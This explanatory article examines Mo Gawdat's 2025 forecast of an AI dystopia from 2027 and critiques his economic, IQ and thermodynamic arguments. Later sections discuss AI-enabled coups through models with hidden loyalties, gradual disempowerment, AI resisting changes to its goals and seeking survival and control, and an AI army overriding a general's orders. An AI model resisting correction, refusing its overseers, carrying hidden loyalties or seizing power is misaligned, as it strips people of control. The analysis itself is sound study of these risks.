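# Mo Gawdat's forecast of a 12-to-15-year AI dystopia beginning in 2027

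## Gawdat's view of AI before 2025

In August 2025 Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who writes books on happiness and technology, forecast a dystopia lasting 12 to 15 years, followed by an age of abundance. He expected a clear decline from 2027. He blamed the people who will control artificial intelligence (AI), not AI itself, and expected conditions to improve once leaders hand their decisions over to AI.

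Gawdat made the forecast in 2025 on *The Diary of a CEO*, the interview podcast of the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. A transcript appears in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). Much of the forecast was older. Gawdat had talked since 2021 about a painful passage to a utopia that machines would create, and by 2023 he had linked the painful part to the years 2027 and 2037. The new element in 2025 was that he no longer thought people would avoid that part.

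### A business executive at Google X

Google X was Google's laboratory for speculative projects, or "moonshots". Mo Gawdat writes on his website that he "led business" there. The laboratory's projects included self-driving cars, Project Loon (internet access from balloons) and Makani (wind power from kites). It never launched a product under its own name. Gawdat explained in Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat*, a 2023 podcast interview, that the cars went to the company Waymo and the AI group Google Brain went into Google proper.

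Gawdat's career was mostly commercial. According to the programme notes for his appearance with Bartlett, The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* (2023), he began as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt, moved to NCR in Abu Dhabi, and spent seven and a half years at Microsoft before he joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets. He moved to Google X in 2013, became its chief business officer, and left in 2018. He says he wrote code well into his fifties, but his job was to connect inventions with the outside world, not to do AI research. Podcast hosts have sometimes blurred this distinction. The host of Young and Profiting introduced him as the foremost expert on AI and its effects, and as part of "the labs that initially created ai". Gawdat can speak from experience about why large technology companies find it so hard to slow down,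 but he has no more authority than other informed observers on how a machine far cleverer than people would behave.

Gawdat was passing by when he saw the event that changed his view. On the floor below his office, a "farm" of robotic arms was learning to grip objects that nobody had programmed them to grip. He described the routine to Bartlett in a June 2023 conversation, which The Singju Post transcribed as *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*. An arm would reach into a basket of children's toys, miss, and show its empty grip to a camera so that the software could record that the movement had failed with that shape and material. After weeks of this, an arm picked up a soft yellow ball one Friday. Gawdat joked to the team about the millions of dollars they had spent on one ball. On Monday, every arm was picking up yellow balls.

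Gawdat's accounts differ on how quickly the arms learned after that. In the earliest, a 2021 interview in the NZ Herald, the other arms could do the same by the next day and could pick up anything two days later. On Young and Profiting, he said that learning to pick up anything took a couple of weeks. The discrepancy matters a little because the story is about speed. Children need two years to learn what the arms learned in weeks, and Gawdat concluded in 2021 that the machines were "very, very fast children" with badly behaved adults to learn from. By 2023 he was also citing the yellow ball as a sign of sentience, since nobody had told the arm how to grip. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because trial and error with a camera can produce a skill that no programmer wrote down, whether or not the machine is aware of anything.

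### *Scary Smart*

Gawdat wrote *Scary Smart* in 2020 and published it in 2021. He addressed it to ordinary readers rather than engineers and regulators, telling them "you are the only one that can fix it" in a passage on Pan Macmillan's page for the book. A reviewer for the British engineering institution IET summarized the argument in three points: AI is coming, nobody can stop it, and it will be smarter than humans. Gawdat's own list of "inevitables" combines the first two and adds that bad things will happen as a result. He explained his reasoning to the permaculture teacher Morag Gamble in *What Future with AI?*, a podcast episode from the weeks around the launch.

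He told her that AI will happen because of rivalry. If Facebook can build it, Google will, and the same goes for China and America. He said a treaty would only drive the work into hiding, and two 14-year-olds in a garage could still continue it. He saw confirmation of this in 2023, when prominent technology figures signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered (in Gawdat's paraphrase) that he could not stop while his competitors went on.

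Gawdat's claim that AI will become smarter than people involves two terms he has used ever since, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a machine that can understand the world at least as well as a human. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) defines it this way and adds that experts thought it was a few years to a few decades away. Gawdat's own definition is stricter, requiring AI that does any task better than humans, though Fortune (2025) reported a looser version, "better at everything than most humans". Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best human abilities. Gawdat expects it almost immediately after AGI, because an AI that is the world's best engineer would take over the design of its own successor. He does not always distinguish the two. In June 2023 he described AGI as one or several brains "massively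 more intelligent than humans", which fits the definition of superintelligence, so anyone checking his dates has to work out which he means.

By "bad things" Gawdat meant accidents, misuse and a fall in the value of human work, rather than a robot uprising. He blamed the stock market crash of 1987, a fall of 22.6%, on primitive trading programs reacting to one another, and asked Gamble to imagine the same with autonomous weapons. He also expected plain software errors, and worried about machines working exactly as intended for a criminal or for a government convinced that it is on the right side. He expected little help from legislation or from research on the control problem, the search for technical ways to keep a more intelligent system within limits, because in his experience the smartest hacker always finds a way through.

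The remaining option, in Gawdat's view, was to raise AI well. He argued that developers write the code that allows a machine to learn, but the machine learns its values from patterns in what people do, especially online. He compared AI to Superman, whose adoptive parents taught him to protect and serve, but who would have used the same powers as a supervillain if a bank robber had raised him. In this comparison, AI's parents are everyone who posts, clicks and replies. Someone who answers an abusive thread courteously gives the machine a different example of what people are like, and he thought that if 1% of humanity did this consistently, the machines would work out the rest.

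The mechanism has some basis. Language models do learn from what people write, and Gawdat later pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. But companies choose the raters and write their instructions, so developers do more of the parenting than he allowed. The 1% claim is even weaker. He cited "my mathematics" in support of it but offered only a comparison, in which a village well costs $100, 99 people give a dollar each, and the hundredth dollar gets the well dug. The last dollar is enough only because the other 99 have already been given, so the comparison undermines the idea that a small minority could produce the result alone.

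Gawdat's example of a school shooting works better. One person kills, hundreds of millions hear of it and disapprove, and an intelligent machine could tell which reaction is typical of humanity. But the machine would not necessarily share the disapproval, since it could know what people value without caring about it. Gawdat partly conceded this. He repeated AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that it is hard to know whether machines will have our best interest in mind, and admitted that he could not say whether they would ever love people unconditionally. Gamble also raised the practical objection that human parents have time to notice and correct their mistakes, while AI learns too fast for the people raising it to do the same. Gawdat replied that a more intelligent learner needs fewer examples, but that does not help if people have already set a bad one.

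The book opens with the author and the reader beside a campfire in the middle of nowhere in 2055, either hiding from the machines or at leisure because of them. The outcome is supposed to depend on the reader's conduct. Yet Gawdat also promised Gamble that they would be at leisure, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would prefer to let everything live. He called this a fourth inevitable. He said he wrote the book to spare people the pain of the 25 years or so in between. So in 2021 Gawdat already expected a bad period followed by a utopia, and the open question was how bad that period had to be.

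### The 2023 warning and its dates

Public interest in AI grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Bartlett brought Gawdat back on 1 June 2023 for what the programme billed as an emergency episode. Gawdat again warned about what people would do with AI. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity of its own accord at zero for at least the next 50 to 100 years, because he expected humans with AI to do the damage first. An earlier human disaster may well be likelier, but that does not reduce the other risk to zero. The nearer dangers he named were mass job losses, a wider gap between rich and poor, and the erosion of truth. He said that at first, one person using AI would take over the work of ten who did not.

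Gawdat based some of his alarm on poor arithmetic. He put ChatGPT's IQ at 155, said GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, and concluded that a machine with an IQ of 1,600 could be months away. IQ ranks a person relative to other people, so multiplying a score by ten has no clear meaning.

Gawdat said people in the field had always agreed to take some precautions until they knew what they were releasing: keep AI off the open internet, do not teach it to write code, and do not let agents (programs that act on their own and give instructions to other AIs) work with it. Companies, he said, had ignored all of them. Explaining his concerns on Young and Profiting, he noted that a new medicine needs a regulator's approval before anyone may sell it, but ChatGPT needed none. He added that a system that can program can produce new versions of itself, and that once other machines are prompting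 it, no human takes part in the cycle. He compared this to Tetris, where a player who has misplaced one block can go on for several minutes but knows how the game will end. He also acknowledged that nothing had yet gone wrong.

Gawdat proposed that governments tax businesses that run on AI at 98%, which would slow them down and pay for the people they displaced. He said the need for universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work, was "much closer than people think", and he expected furlough schemes like those of the Covid pandemic within a year. Bartlett objected that AI companies would move to Dubai to avoid the tax. Gawdat agreed and said he had never claimed to have an answer.

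He was generous with dates in these years, and they moved.

| | Gamble, 2021 | The Singju Post, June 2023 | Young and Profiting, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, or a machine as the smartest being on Earth | 2029, citing the futurist Ray Kurzweil | no year for AGI | "2027 or earlier" |
| AI a billion times smarter than humans | 2049 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Disruption becomes plain | no year | 2025 or 2026 | "first patients" in 2027 |
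| Turning point | utopia by 2055 | 2037 "pivotal", improvement in the 2040s | troubles possible until 2037 |

Gawdat's accounts of his own earlier forecasts are unreliable. In 2023 he told Bartlett that the book put the billionfold machine in 2045, but in 2021 he had attributed that year to Kurzweil and given 2049 as his own forecast. The description of his Talks at Google appearance for the book also gives 2049. In August 2025 he said that he had predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 2027. That claim holds, although he left out the qualifier "or earlier". He made no such prediction on Bartlett's programme in June 2023, but he told listeners to Young and Profiting that most scientists would say 2029 and "I say it's 2027 or earlier".

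The same interview comes closest to the later forecast in other ways too. Gawdat divided the growth of AI into an infancy, when people can still shape it, an "angry teenager" stage, and a benevolent maturity. Walker & Dunlop, a property finance company that hosted him to discuss the book, summarised the teenage stage as one in which machines resent human attempts to control them. On Young and Profiting he stressed a different danger, that AI would by then be powerful and still partly controlled by people, some of them bad. He called this a "midterm dystopia", placed it between 2023 and 2037, and said people might struggle through it "unless we do action right now".

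### "No escaping that"

In August 2025 he dropped the condition. He told Bartlett that when they had last discussed *Scary Smart* he was still saying that "there are things we can do to change the course", but that he now believed a short-term dystopia was coming and there was "no escaping that". He expected it to alter seven areas of life, from freedom to power, and had coined the acronym FACE RIPS for them. He had also begun to build AI products himself, hoping they would come to understand people.

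Gawdat noted how fast AI had advanced since ChatGPT, but he cited no discovery that had ruled out the better course. A few minutes later he said that it was still "completely within our hands" to use AI for something better, but that he did not think humanity had the awareness to do so. His "no escaping" is a judgement about what people will choose, and these are the same people whose good behaviour was supposed to raise the machines well.

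## The August 2025 forecast and its seven parts

In The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat tells Bartlett that signs of the dystopia appeared in 2024, that more would come in 2026, and that there would be "a clear slip in 27". He counted the whole period "exactly as 12 to 15 years". But he did not say when the count starts, and his other remarks in the conversation lead to different end dates.

| Gawdat's remark | Counted from | End of the dystopia |
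|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 years, with the slope beginning in 2027 | 2027 | 2039 to 2042 |
| "the next 12 to 15 years", which have "already started" | August 2025 | 2037 to 2040 |
| "a total utopia in 10 to 15 years time" | August 2025 | 2035 to 2040 |

Only 2039 and 2040 fall within all three ranges. The earliest and latest end dates are seven years apart, so the slip predicted for 2027 is the part of the schedule that can best be tested against events.

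Gawdat was no more consistent in Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, a podcast interview with Geoff Nielson. He first said the "second dilemma", when competition forces leaders to hand decisions over to AI, was 12 to 15 years away. Minutes later he expected the complete handover in 5 to 7 years, or 12 at most, although by his own definition the two are the same event. He also told Nielson that people could still change how long and how severe the dystopia would be, and that it might turn out to be "a blip", which is hard to reconcile with an exact count of years.

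When Bartlett asked why the dystopia would begin in 2027, Gawdat answered with an argument about war. Lenders and arms makers profit from it, he said, and the world spent $2.71 trillion on its armed forces in 2024. Weapons lose their value over 10 to 30 years, so he concluded that many current wars serve to use up old stock and make room for new orders. But an army can replace old weapons without firing them, and nothing in the argument is specific to 2027. The date fits better with his forecast for AGI, which he had just moved from 2027 to 2026 at the latest, but he did not make that connection.

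The press simplified the schedule further. The headline of Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* gave only the upper end of the range, though the article gave both. The article also added examples that Gawdat had not used, such as sexualised images from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok and a 456% rise in cryptocurrency scams. Burleigh's *AI is gutting workforces* (Fortune, 2025) concentrated on jobs and on Gawdat's warning to chief executives that AI would replace them too.

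### Power, freedom and accountability

The letters of FACE RIPS stand for freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power, which drives most of the others. Gawdat gave the final S no meaning.

Gawdat expects AI to concentrate power and spread it at the same time. He thinks power concentrates in the hands of whoever owns the tool that does the work. In his account, the best hunter in a tribe had only a spear and could feed the others for a few more days, while the best farmer had soil to grow crops and gained an estate. Industrialists became millionaires with factories, and technologists became billionaires with networks. He expects the owners of AI's "digital soil" to gain more than any of them, and was sure that someone would be a trillionaire before 2030.

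Cheap technology gives small groups a way to hurt large ones. Gawdat's example was the Houthis in Yemen, who use drones costing about $3,000 against warships and aircraft worth hundreds of millions. People at the top can no longer tell where the next threat will come from, so he expects them to turn to surveillance and "forced compliance".

His own evidence casts some doubt on the concentration. He told Bartlett that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched leading models at a thirtieth of the cost and released its model for anyone to run offline. He also thought several companies might reach superintelligence within months of one another. A cheap threat also does not always lead to repression. Later in the interview, he cited nuclear weapons as a case where rivals had accepted limits because everyone was in danger. Repression is more likely when the weaker side can do enough damage to frighten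 the stronger side but not enough to make it negotiate, a condition he did not discuss.

Loss of freedom follows from this surveillance, and Gawdat described it partly from experience. He said his bank suspends his account every six weeks and asks for another document, which it does not ask of colleagues of other ethnicities. A digital system can exclude someone in this way without AI. His example of an AI agent is more relevant. A person who asks an agent to arrange a trip may get a British Airways ticket instead of an Emirates one because somebody earns more from the sale. Nobody has forbidden the traveller to fly Emirates, but someone who has handed over all such tasks would never notice losing the choice.

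Gawdat called accountability "the problem with our world today". He said leaders once had to justify themselves to the public but have discovered that they can ignore it. He mentioned war crimes, American tariffs imposed without Congress and the unreleased Epstein files. His only point specific to AI was that nobody can make a developer explain or stop a system that could turn the world upside down. He also said that citizens have no ability to do anything. But his closing advice assumes that some accountability is left, because he urged citizens to press their governments to regulate the use of AI, for example by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

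### Connection, reality and innovation

The interview has much less on these three. On human connection, Gawdat mostly asked Bartlett whether social media had really connected people. He had given a fuller answer three months earlier in *Broken Promises* (Gawdat, 2025), a post from his book in progress, *Alive*. He argues there that technology companies sell connection but make their money from people using their products. His example is a dating app that promises love but delivers "an endless stream of junk dates" that keeps people on the app. He also called social media the main cause of a loneliness epidemic, without giving evidence.

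On the Moonshots Podcast (June 2025), he extended the worry to AI that can fool people into treating it as their best friend. The commercial incentive would be the same, but the product would be the companion itself. He did not forecast how many people would withdraw from one another, or when.

Gawdat puts equality under the same letter as connection, and his argument about it depends on IQ. He estimated that AI already adds 50 to 80 points to his own. If AI can add 4,000 points to everyone's IQ in three years, he reasoned, one person will have 4,100 and another 4,130, and the difference will no longer matter. He also said that IQ is "exponential", meaning that the last 50 points are bigger than all the others combined.

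An IQ point is not worth more at higher scores. Test designers set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall within 15 points of it. High scores quickly become rarer, with about one person in 44 above 130 and one in 31,000 above 160, but rarity doesn't measure how much more able those people are. A score of 4,000 means no more than the 1,600 Gawdat talked of in 2023. If each point were worth more than the last, his own argument would fail, because 30 points would matter far more at 4,100 than at 100. A more modest version of his argument still holds. If machines do most of the thinking, differences in talent between people will matter less, and differences in the AI they can afford will matter more. Only people who own no AI would then be equals, as his account of power implies.

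Gawdat was more specific about reality with Nielson than with Bartlett. He described an "Age of Mind Manipulation" in which feeds persuade people on each side of a conflict that everyone agrees with them. He told Digital Disruption that chatbots add a further problem, because Google's search engine used to return a million links and leave users to decide, whereas ChatGPT gives one answer and presents it as the truth. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since few people read past the first links and a chatbot will list competing views if asked, but users have to know there are competing views to ask for. Gawdat showed how easily this goes wrong in the same interview, when he relied on an answer from Trixie, the AI with which he is writing *Alive*, to argue that fear of a German atomic bomb had been unfounded.

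He also told Bartlett about a stranger way that reality could change. A government that finds UBI too expensive could put people in one-by-three-metre rooms, with a headset and a sedative, and let them live whole lives in a virtual world for 23 hours a day. Gawdat called this "creepy" but later described it as the most humane way to handle UBI, provided nobody was forced into it.

Gawdat never returned to innovation as a part of the acronym. The closest he came to giving a mechanism was "self-evolving" AI, his term for AI that designs its own successors. He argued that once one company worked this way, every competitor would have to copy it. His example was Google's AlphaEvolve, which he described as four AIs working in a loop: one looks for weak points in the code, one defines the problem, one writes a solution and one assesses it.

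Gawdat thought AlphaEvolve had improved Google's AI infrastructure by about 8%, but asked not to be quoted on the number. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported lower figures, a 0.7% saving in Google's worldwide computing resources and a 1% cut in the training time of its Gemini models. These savings are valuable at Google's scale, and they show an AI improving the process that produces AI. But an intelligence explosion would require each round of improvement to make the next one larger, and a single 1% saving cannot show whether that happens.

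Gawdat also worried about how people would use these inventions. He said on the Moonshots Podcast that the four biggest investments in AI were "killing gambling spying and selling", by which he meant autonomous weapons, trading, surveillance and advertising, but he gave no figures. The largest project he mentioned to Bartlett, the $500 billion Stargate programme, was for general computing infrastructure that could serve these or other purposes.

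### Economics: who buys the products?

Gawdat's economic argument begins with what he calls labour arbitrage, in which an employer pays a worker a dollar and sells the result for two. He applies this to materials and factories too, because other workers dug up the materials and built the factories, and somebody took a margin each time. He considers this the basis of capitalism. Once AI replaces mental work, and robots replace physical work three to five years later, he argues, there will be no labour left to buy cheaply.

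The account resembles Karl Marx's theory of surplus value. It leaves out the returns that owners get from land, patents or a lack of competitors, which would survive automation. A company with a robot factory and no rivals could still charge two dollars for something that costs one dollar to make, so ending labour arbitrage would not by itself end profit.

His stronger point is that workers are also customers, so if households lose their wages, companies may be unable to sell what their machines make. He told Bartlett that 62% of the American economy is "consumption, it's not production". The share is about 68%, which helps his case a little, but he is wrong to contrast consumption with production. Gross domestic product measures what a country produces, and consumption is the part of it that households buy. Gawdat was still making the argument a year later. According to The Diary Of CEO's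 *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), the notes for his next appearance, capitalism breaks when AI replaces the workers who are also the buyers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose wages fund 60 of every 100 units of spending in an economy. AI eliminates a fifth of wages, so workers lose 12 units, and UBI replaces half of that loss. Total spending falls by 6, to 94, and companies that sell less may then lay off more people.

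But demand need not fall. If AI also makes goods 6% cheaper, the remaining 94 units buy as much as 100 did before. If prices stay the same, the 12 units that employers no longer pay in wages become profit, and a tax of 6 to fund the UBI leaves the owners with 6. If they spend all of it, whether on yachts or new data centres, total spending returns to 100. If they spend half, it falls only to 97. Even then, workers as a group have 54 units instead of 60, and prices would have to fall by 10% for them to buy as much as before. Total demand can therefore stay the same while most people become poorer.

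This second outcome is closer to what Gawdat fears most. He compares it to the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live away from Earth and leave everyone else behind. He argued that taxes on the owners of AI and robots would fund UBI, and that an owner who thinks in terms of labour arbitrage would see the recipients as people who produce nothing and cost money. The payments would shrink and might eventually stop.

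The *Elysium* argument is in tension with the one about lost customers. Owners who still need buyers have a selfish reason to support UBI, because the money comes back to them in sales. They lose that reason only when their machines can make everything they want without a mass market. Gawdat combines the two arguments, but the situations they describe would have to occur at different stages, and governments would have time in between to make the payments hard to cut. State pensions have lasted because pensioners vote, even though retired people produce nothing for an employer. Whether UBI would last in the same way depends on whether votes still count, so Gawdat's economic forecast depends on his claims about power and accountability.

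Gawdat suggested that military budgets could pay for a gentler transition. By his figures, 10 to 12% of the world's military spending would end extreme poverty, and a similar share would provide universal health care. Even the entire $2.71 trillion in annual military spending would not come close to funding UBI for everyone, because divided among 8.2 billion people it comes to about $330 each per year.

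### Will there be new jobs?

All of this assumes that people who lose their jobs will not find others. Bartlett raised the usual objection several times, that new jobs will appear. He said that when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, people found more uses for it and the coal industry grew. He suggested that software could do the same, and that people might also want more of what machines cannot offer, such as his girlfriend's breathwork retreats. Gawdat had just said he was not sure about anything, but he called the idea of new jobs "100% crap", a phrase Burleigh also quoted.

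His reply to the breathwork example was better than the slogan. He accepted that demand for human connection would grow, but asked how many jobs it could provide compared with accounting, and who would pay for the retreats. The customers are people with salaries, and someone on UBI cannot ask the government for extra money for a class. He also thought partial automation was enough to put people out of work. Bartlett said he would keep his three assistants and give them different work, such as looking after his sick dog, but Gawdat wondered whether he would still need three. He gave the example, with invented numbers, of a call centre going from 2,000 agents to 1,800, and said somebody has to think about the other 200.

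Gawdat's main example of job loss was his own startup, Emma, which uses AI to help people find and keep a partner. He said he was building it with Senad, another engineer, and "a lot of AIs", where it would once have taken 350 developers. He also told Bartlett that he was doing it because he could, that money was not the aim, and that building things no longer takes much money. This doesn't mean that 348 people lost their jobs, because the project would probably not have existed if he had needed to pay 350 salaries. In that case, Emma is an example of Bartlett's point that people make more software when it becomes cheaper, though this doesn't show whether it will create jobs for anyone else.

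Gawdat challenged Bartlett to name one new job, other than those based on human connection, that an AI or a robot could not do. That is a poor test, because people have rarely been able to name future jobs. *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues, found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But Gawdat had a reason to think people would stop finding new kinds of work. Earlier machines replaced muscles, and people moved into work that needed their minds. If AI can learn a new task as soon as somebody invents it, people may have no new work to move into.

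Economists clarified the dispute in 2025 but did not settle it. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of them, including some who did not use chatbots themselves. For example, a teacher may have to check homework for AI use. This is evidence that AI creates work as well as removing it, but it predates capable agents, and new tasks do not necessarily mean new jobs.

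Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still have some work, but their wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. So Gawdat could be wrong that there will be no jobs but right that most people will no longer be able to live well from them. The main question is whether AI will be able to do all this work, and how cheaply.

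Gawdat's timing is less clear than his conclusion. He told Bartlett that 10% to 50% of developers, graphic designers and similar workers would be out of a job, but gave no date. He expects human workers to remain useful during an era of "augmented intelligence", when people and AI work together, and to lose their place in the era of "machine mastery" that follows. In May 2025, he wrote that the first era was already ending after a little more than two years, but in June he said on the Moonshots Podcast that it would last 5 to 10 years. A paralegal deciding whether to retrain would need to leave now on the first estimate, but could have most of a decade to prepare on the second. Manual workers should have longer in either case, since robots are not ready and factories will need years to build enough of them. Gawdat thought plumbing was safe for another five to ten years.

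Gawdat described one way to avoid the losses, in which everyone would keep a job but work ten hours a week and let AI do 60% of the work, so companies would still have customers with money to spend. Bartlett objected that the most ruthless country would beat any country that tried this. Gawdat pointed to nuclear agreements and to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many nations jointly fund, as proof that rivals can cooperate, and said the only barrier was "a capitalist mindset".

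## Why he blames people and trusts AI to rule

The "capitalist mindset" is one part of a longer argument, in which people cause the dystopia and AI ends it. Gawdat gave it in fragments to Bartlett and Nielson. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. Technology magnifies human abilities. A car lets someone travel many times faster than on foot, and AI will magnify whatever its owners intend in the same way.
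2. The people who run countries and companies have bad aims, or work under incentives that reward bad conduct.
3. None of them can afford to slow down alone. This is the first dilemma, which Gawdat used to call the first inevitable.
4. For some years, very capable machines will therefore serve people who misuse them. He described the dystopia to Bartlett as super intelligent AI "reporting to stupid leaders".
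5. Competition then forces those leaders to let AI make the decisions, because a rival who does so will act faster and better. This is the second dilemma. In 2026 he called a similar step the "fourth inevitable", his 2021 name for the machines' eventual benevolence.
6. AI rules well, stops the wars and makes goods almost free.

Steps 1 to 4 are about misuse, and many researchers would accept some version of them. Steps 5 and 6 need separate support, because someone can distrust today's leaders without trusting a machine to replace them.

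### Bad leaders or bad incentives?

Gawdat gives conflicting accounts of what is wrong with the leaders. According to The Singju Post, he told Bartlett that the only way to a better world was for "the evil people at the top" to be replaced with AI. He also attacked "the Altman", a type of Californian disruptor he named after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But he praised Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as ethical people who "have no choice", and said the law obliges Pichai to keep advancing AI for Google's shareholders. The legal claim is too strong, since American courts give directors wide discretion over how they serve shareholders, but the commercial pressure is real. If that pressure makes good people race, replacing them with machines under the same pressure would not remove the cause.

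*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives careful support to the case against individual leaders. It argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, that check disappears. A head of state could staff the army with AI loyal to one person, a company executive could build a hidden loyalty into models that others come to rely on, or a small group could keep the best systems for hacking and weapons design to itself.

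This gives Gawdat's fourth step a clearer mechanism than he did. It also creates a problem for his ending, because a ruler with loyal machines can delegate every decision to them and stay in power. The loyalty may outlast the ruler if those machines help train their successors.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues support his point about incentives in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and their argument doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and losing influence over either the economy or the government weakens people's influence over the other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies will respond more to those companies,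 which can then influence who receives an income. Gawdat's fear that UBI payments would shrink fits this pattern.

Gawdat expects handing power to AI to rescue people, but Kulveit and colleagues see the handover itself as the danger. People as a whole can lose the means to change course even if each decision to delegate makes sense to the person making it and each AI does what its owner asks.

### What leaders would hand over

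Gawdat explained the second dilemma to Digital Disruption using the examples of a law firm and an army. Once one firm uses AI, the others must use it too or become irrelevant. Once an AI controls the missiles on one side, the other side cannot respond in time without an AI of its own, so the generals no longer make the decision.

Competition does push leaders to hand decisions to AI, and the military example is strong because speed matters in war. But leaders can hand over decisions and still set the goals those decisions serve. Law firm partners can let AI write every brief while they choose the clients and take the profits, and a general can leave targeting to a machine but still choose which war to fight.

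Gawdat expects the machine to reject the purpose as well. In the scene he described to Nielson, a general orders an AI army to kill a million people. The AI asks the general why he is so stupid, when it could talk to the other side's AI "in a microsecond" and save everyone. But the general adopted AI to win, so if one model refuses to fight, he has reason to replace it with one that will. In the meantime, a rival with an obedient model gains an advantage. The competition that drives step 5 therefore favours obedient models, which are the least likely to deliver step 6.

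The order of events is also a problem. If great intelligence makes a mind kind, the superintelligent AI in step 4 should refuse its stupid leaders at once, and the dystopia should be short. If it obeys them for years, either intelligence is not enough to make it kind or the leaders have found a way to control it. Gawdat told Bartlett that people will set bad objectives before AI is "intelligent enough to make autonomous decisions". That answer requires a threshold, somewhere above superintelligence, at which AI stops obeying its leaders and becomes benevolent.

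Gawdat told Nielson that people do more good as they become more intelligent, but only up to a point. He said their effect turns negative when they are clever enough to be politicians or corporate leaders but not clever enough to talk to their enemies, then recovers with still more intelligence. He gave no data for this, and the recovery, which his case for AI rule depends on, would require more intelligence than anyone has observed.

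### The minimum energy principle

Gawdat expects the recovery mainly because of an argument from physics. The universe tends towards disorder, or entropy. He argues that intelligence brings order, and that the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so. Killing a million people wastes "energy, explosives, money, power and people", so he concludes that a superintelligent AI will not do it. He calls this the minimum energy principle.

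In thermodynamics, the minimum energy principle is that a closed system with fixed entropy settles into its state of lowest energy, much as a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. It does not explain how a mind chooses its aims. Creating order in one place also does not reduce disorder overall. A refrigerator, for example, cools the food inside it by warming the kitchen. Greater efficiency does not guarantee lower consumption either, as Bartlett's example of steam engines and coal already showed.

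A more basic difficulty is that efficiency depends on the goal. Suppose one AI must supply a city with clean water at the lowest cost, and another must empty the city at the lowest cost. The second might cut off the water, and neither would be wasting anything. Gawdat can count deaths as waste only if he assumes the AI values people's lives, which is what he set out to prove.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gawdat credits with warning about AI long before he did, argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He adds that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same aims along the way, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their present goals.

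Gawdat told Bartlett that if leaders ordered an AI to reduce humanity from 7 billion people to one, it would eventually conclude "that's the wrong objective". But an AI that really had this goal would resist changing it, because the change would leave more people alive, which is the outcome it is trying to prevent. It could understand why people object and still resist.

Bartlett asked whether an efficient AI would object to the demands people make on health and social services. Gawdat said that would "definitely be true", and that the AI would also stop people flying back and forth between London and California. Bartlett said his future children would be an inefficiency too. Gawdat replied that this was so only "if you assume that life is an inefficiency". He said life thrives by having more deer, not by killing the tigers. The tiger eats the weakest deer, its droppings feed the trees, and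 the deer eat the leaves.

The reply replaces the goal of least waste with the goal of more life, which does not follow from efficiency. An ecosystem can also flourish while many of its animals, such as the weaker deer, die young, so an AI that managed the Earth on this model could preserve humanity without caring much about particular people.

In 2026 Gawdat also argued that the circle of care widens as life evolves. The philosopher Peter Singer gave a more careful version of a similar idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer traced altruism to kin and small groups, and argued that reasoning can extend it because someone who defends a rule in public has to accept that it applies to strangers too. But early altruism evolved among creatures that shared genes or needed one another's help, and a superintelligent machine might share no genes with people and need nothing from them. People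 have also widened their own concern unevenly, extending it to whales and pandas while keeping billions of chickens in cages and sheds.

### The best case for a kind AI

One better argument for Gawdat's optimism than thermodynamics is that war is wasteful for the countries that fight it. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, because of this waste, there is usually a settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each hides its strength or cannot trust the other to keep a promise. Two AIs that could inspect each other's calculations and bind themselves to a deal might find the settlement, which is roughly what Gawdat's AI army proposes to do. But the deal could be unfair, since two powerful AIs could avoid a war by dividing up a weaker country.

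Bostrom's argument also leaves room for Gawdat's view, because it concerns which minds are possible, and developers do not pick goals at random. They train models on human writing, then reward them for being helpful and declining to cause harm. Such a model may well start closer to human values than an arbitrary mind would. *Scary Smart* made this argument earlier, and it supports a hope about training without relying on a law of physics.

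Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. This reverses the roles in Gawdat's Superman comparison, where people are the parents. Hinton agrees with Gawdat that people will not stay in charge by force, and that care is a better hope than control. But Gawdat expects care to come with intelligence, while Hinton thinks developers must find a way to build it in, though he admitted he did not know how. Without built-in care, he expected AI to seek survival and more control.

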